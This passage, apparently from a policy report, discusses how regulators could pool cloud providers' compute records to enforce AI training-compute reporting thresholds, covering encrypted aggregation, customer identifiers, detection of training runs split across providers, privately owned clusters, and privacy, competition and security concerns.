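The best working precedent for the encrypted version comes from research on pay. Boston University's *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023) explains how employers in Greater Boston enter payroll data into software that splits it into pieces and masks them with random numbers. The council collects data this way every two years and sees only the combined results. One round covered 156,000 employees, or 14 percent of the area's workforce, according to Boston University's *Addressing the Gender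 & Racial Wage Gaps with Data Science*. Boston University's *From Data to Policy* describes a platform, launched in May 2025, that applies the method to a Massachusetts mandate requiring companies above a certain size to submit payroll data every year.

The Massachusetts example shows that competing companies can meet a reporting duty this way, but the state's task is easier than a compute regulator's in two respects. The state wants statistics about a whole workforce, while a compute regulator wants the name of any developer above the threshold. The state's task also doesn't require working out whether two employers' records concern the same person. The Open Data Institute's *PETs in Practice* found relatively few case studies of the technique.

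### Matching customers across providers

All three designs fail if the two halves of a model appear under different customer names. This can happen for ordinary commercial reasons. A developer might rent from one cloud in its own name, from another through a foreign subsidiary and from a third through a reseller.

Providers need to agree beforehand on an identifier for each customer, because software can't rely on names. A person can see that "Example AI Ltd" and "Example AI Limited" are the same company, but the two names have different digital fingerprints, so an encrypted calculation would treat them as different companies. One candidate is the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that banks already use for companies. The record should hold one identifier for the customer and another for its ultimate parent, which the provider would find through the ownership checks described in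 the previous section.

Those checks will miss some links. Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries* cites an analysis by the research firm Kharon, which estimated that the now-suspended rule on affiliates of listed companies could affect thousands of hidden subsidiaries. That gives a rough idea of how many companies a name search would miss.

Grouping records by parent company can also cause a false alarm if it combines the compute of two laboratories training unrelated models. The clearing house should add up compute by model when both providers hold the same model identifier, and by parent company when they don't. When a parent company's total is high, the clearing house should ask which models the compute was used for.

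Resellers can cause two kinds of error. If a reseller doesn't disclose its customers, the cloud provider sees one very large customer instead of many small ones. If both the reseller and the cloud provider report the same chips, the developer's compute is counted twice. In the example, double counting Provider A's share would raise the total from 1.25 to 1.87 × 10^25 FLOP. To prevent double counting, each report should include the reservation number from the company that runs the machines. Rules proposed under Executive Order 14110 would have helped with the first error by making foreign resellers of American cloud services identify their customers.

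One way to protect privacy during matching is to divide the work between a registry and the clearing house. The registry could assign identifiers without seeing any compute data, and the clearing house could add up compute totals without seeing names. Only the regulator could link names to compute totals, and only for a flagged case.

### Detecting a training run split between providers

Some developers might divide a run so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of dividing bank deposits to avoid reports. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (2026) that pooled records could usually reveal it.

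Seferis and Fist's method first screens individual jobs. It labels a job "training" if the customer has declared it to be training. Otherwise, it checks whether the job's total operations, its speed and the network bandwidth between its machines each exceed a set level. A job that exceeds all three levels counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as "potentially training". The level for total operations is far below the legal threshold, so that the screen catches the parts of a larger run. For a threshold of 10^26, they suggest 10^24.

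The second stage adds up one customer's flagged jobs when they follow one another, run at the same time and exchange a lot of data, or do some combination of the two. If the combined operations or speed exceeds a limit, the method marks the customer for inspection.

Seferis and Fist rely on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
- Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and similar measurements without reading customers' code.
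- Providers verify who their customers are.
- Providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body.
- Developers want to finish training a model within about 18 months.

The fourth assumption is the main obstacle, because no such reporting system exists. The first assumption is more plausible for the largest models than for models near the EU threshold. Provider A needed only 4,000 H100s for its half of the example model, and many more than ten companies can probably supply that many.

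The last assumption lets the method screen customers by how fast they use compute. Seferis and Fist would set the limit so low that a developer who stayed under it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model, by which time the field would have moved on. For a threshold of 10^26 operations and a period of three years, the limit equals about 1,070 H100s at full speed. For the EU's threshold of 10^25, it equals about 107. A limit that low would flag many ordinary customers, including companies that only run inference.

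Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms because they expect to inspect only a handful of companies. That is reasonable at 10^26 but much less so at 10^25, where the regulator would need a better way to separate training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari object that the defence fails if customers can disguise training well enough to fool each cloud's classifier. Seferis and Fist had already argued that disguise can add activity to a job but can't reduce the computation that training needs. That answers the objection for the first, coarse screen, which relies mostly on billing data, but it doesn't help an investigator decide which of several hundred flagged customers to visit.

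Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is "probably both feasible and practical" by reasoning through the ways a training run could be split across providers. They did not run the method on real or simulated records, so its detection and false-alarm rates are unknown. They concede that advances in decentralised training could defeat it and want governments to follow that research closely. A first test could use old billing records from a few clouds that include known multi-provider training runs.

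### Clusters that no cloud rents out

Pooled cloud records don't cover training that developers run on their own chips, as several leading developers do. If a model were trained half on a private cluster and half on a cloud, the records would include only half the compute used. The cluster's owner could report to the same clearing house as cloud providers, but it would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections for such companies.

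An inspector would start with the number of chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a central registry of chip serial numbers and owners, though it would need help from foreign governments to cover chips that change owners abroad. The EU already requires owners of data centres with 500 kilowatts or more of computing equipment to report their energy performance, which could at least help inspectors find large private sites.

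The owner could then show that its chips were busy with something else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method that adds up the declared and verified work and compares it with the chips' total capacity. If too little capacity is left over for a large training run, the owner passes the check.

Suppose a company owns 5,000 H100s, which provide 10.8 million chip-hours over 90 days. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP would take about 2.8 million chip-hours even at the full BF16 speed. If the company can account for more than 8 million chip-hours, it has shown that too few remained for such a run in BF16. FP8 is twice as fast, so the company would have to account for about 9.4 million to rule out a run in that format.

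Chip-hours are a better unit than operations for combining providers' records. The same source warns that an owner might declare a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because of recomputation, and the difference would look like undeclared work. Somebody still has to verify the declared work, for example by repeating samples of it.

The FlexHEG log described earlier, also outlined in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), would attach to each finished model a record of the total compute used to train it, whoever owned the chips. That would make pooled records unnecessary, but nobody has deployed the hardware.

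### Privacy, competition and theft

The privacy objection is strongest against a scheme that covers every cloud customer. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that checking only direct buyers of very large amounts of compute would barely affect consumers' privacy. Confidentiality between companies and governments is a harder problem. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. Foreign customers have reason to ask what else an American compute database might be used for, so the law that creates one should limit its use to enforcing compute rules.

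Competition authorities would worry if a few large cloud providers exchanged figures on customers and capacity, because this could help the providers coordinate prices or divide the market. Google, Amazon and Microsoft could also learn from the figures when a rival AI developer was preparing a new model. Heim and colleagues therefore say that any exchange must take account of competition law. A clearing house can reduce the risk if it collects no prices, never gives one provider's figures to another and employs nobody who works for a provider. The providers would probably still want a written exemption before they sent anything.

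A central database would also attract thieves, because it would show which companies were training large models, where, and on how many chips. Competitors and foreign intelligence services would value that information. An encrypted calculation is the best protection because it leaves no central collection of usage records to steal. With the other designs, the central body could delete each provider's figures after checking a total, as long as the law required providers to keep the originals. If the developer resumed training the model a year later, the central body could request the figures again.
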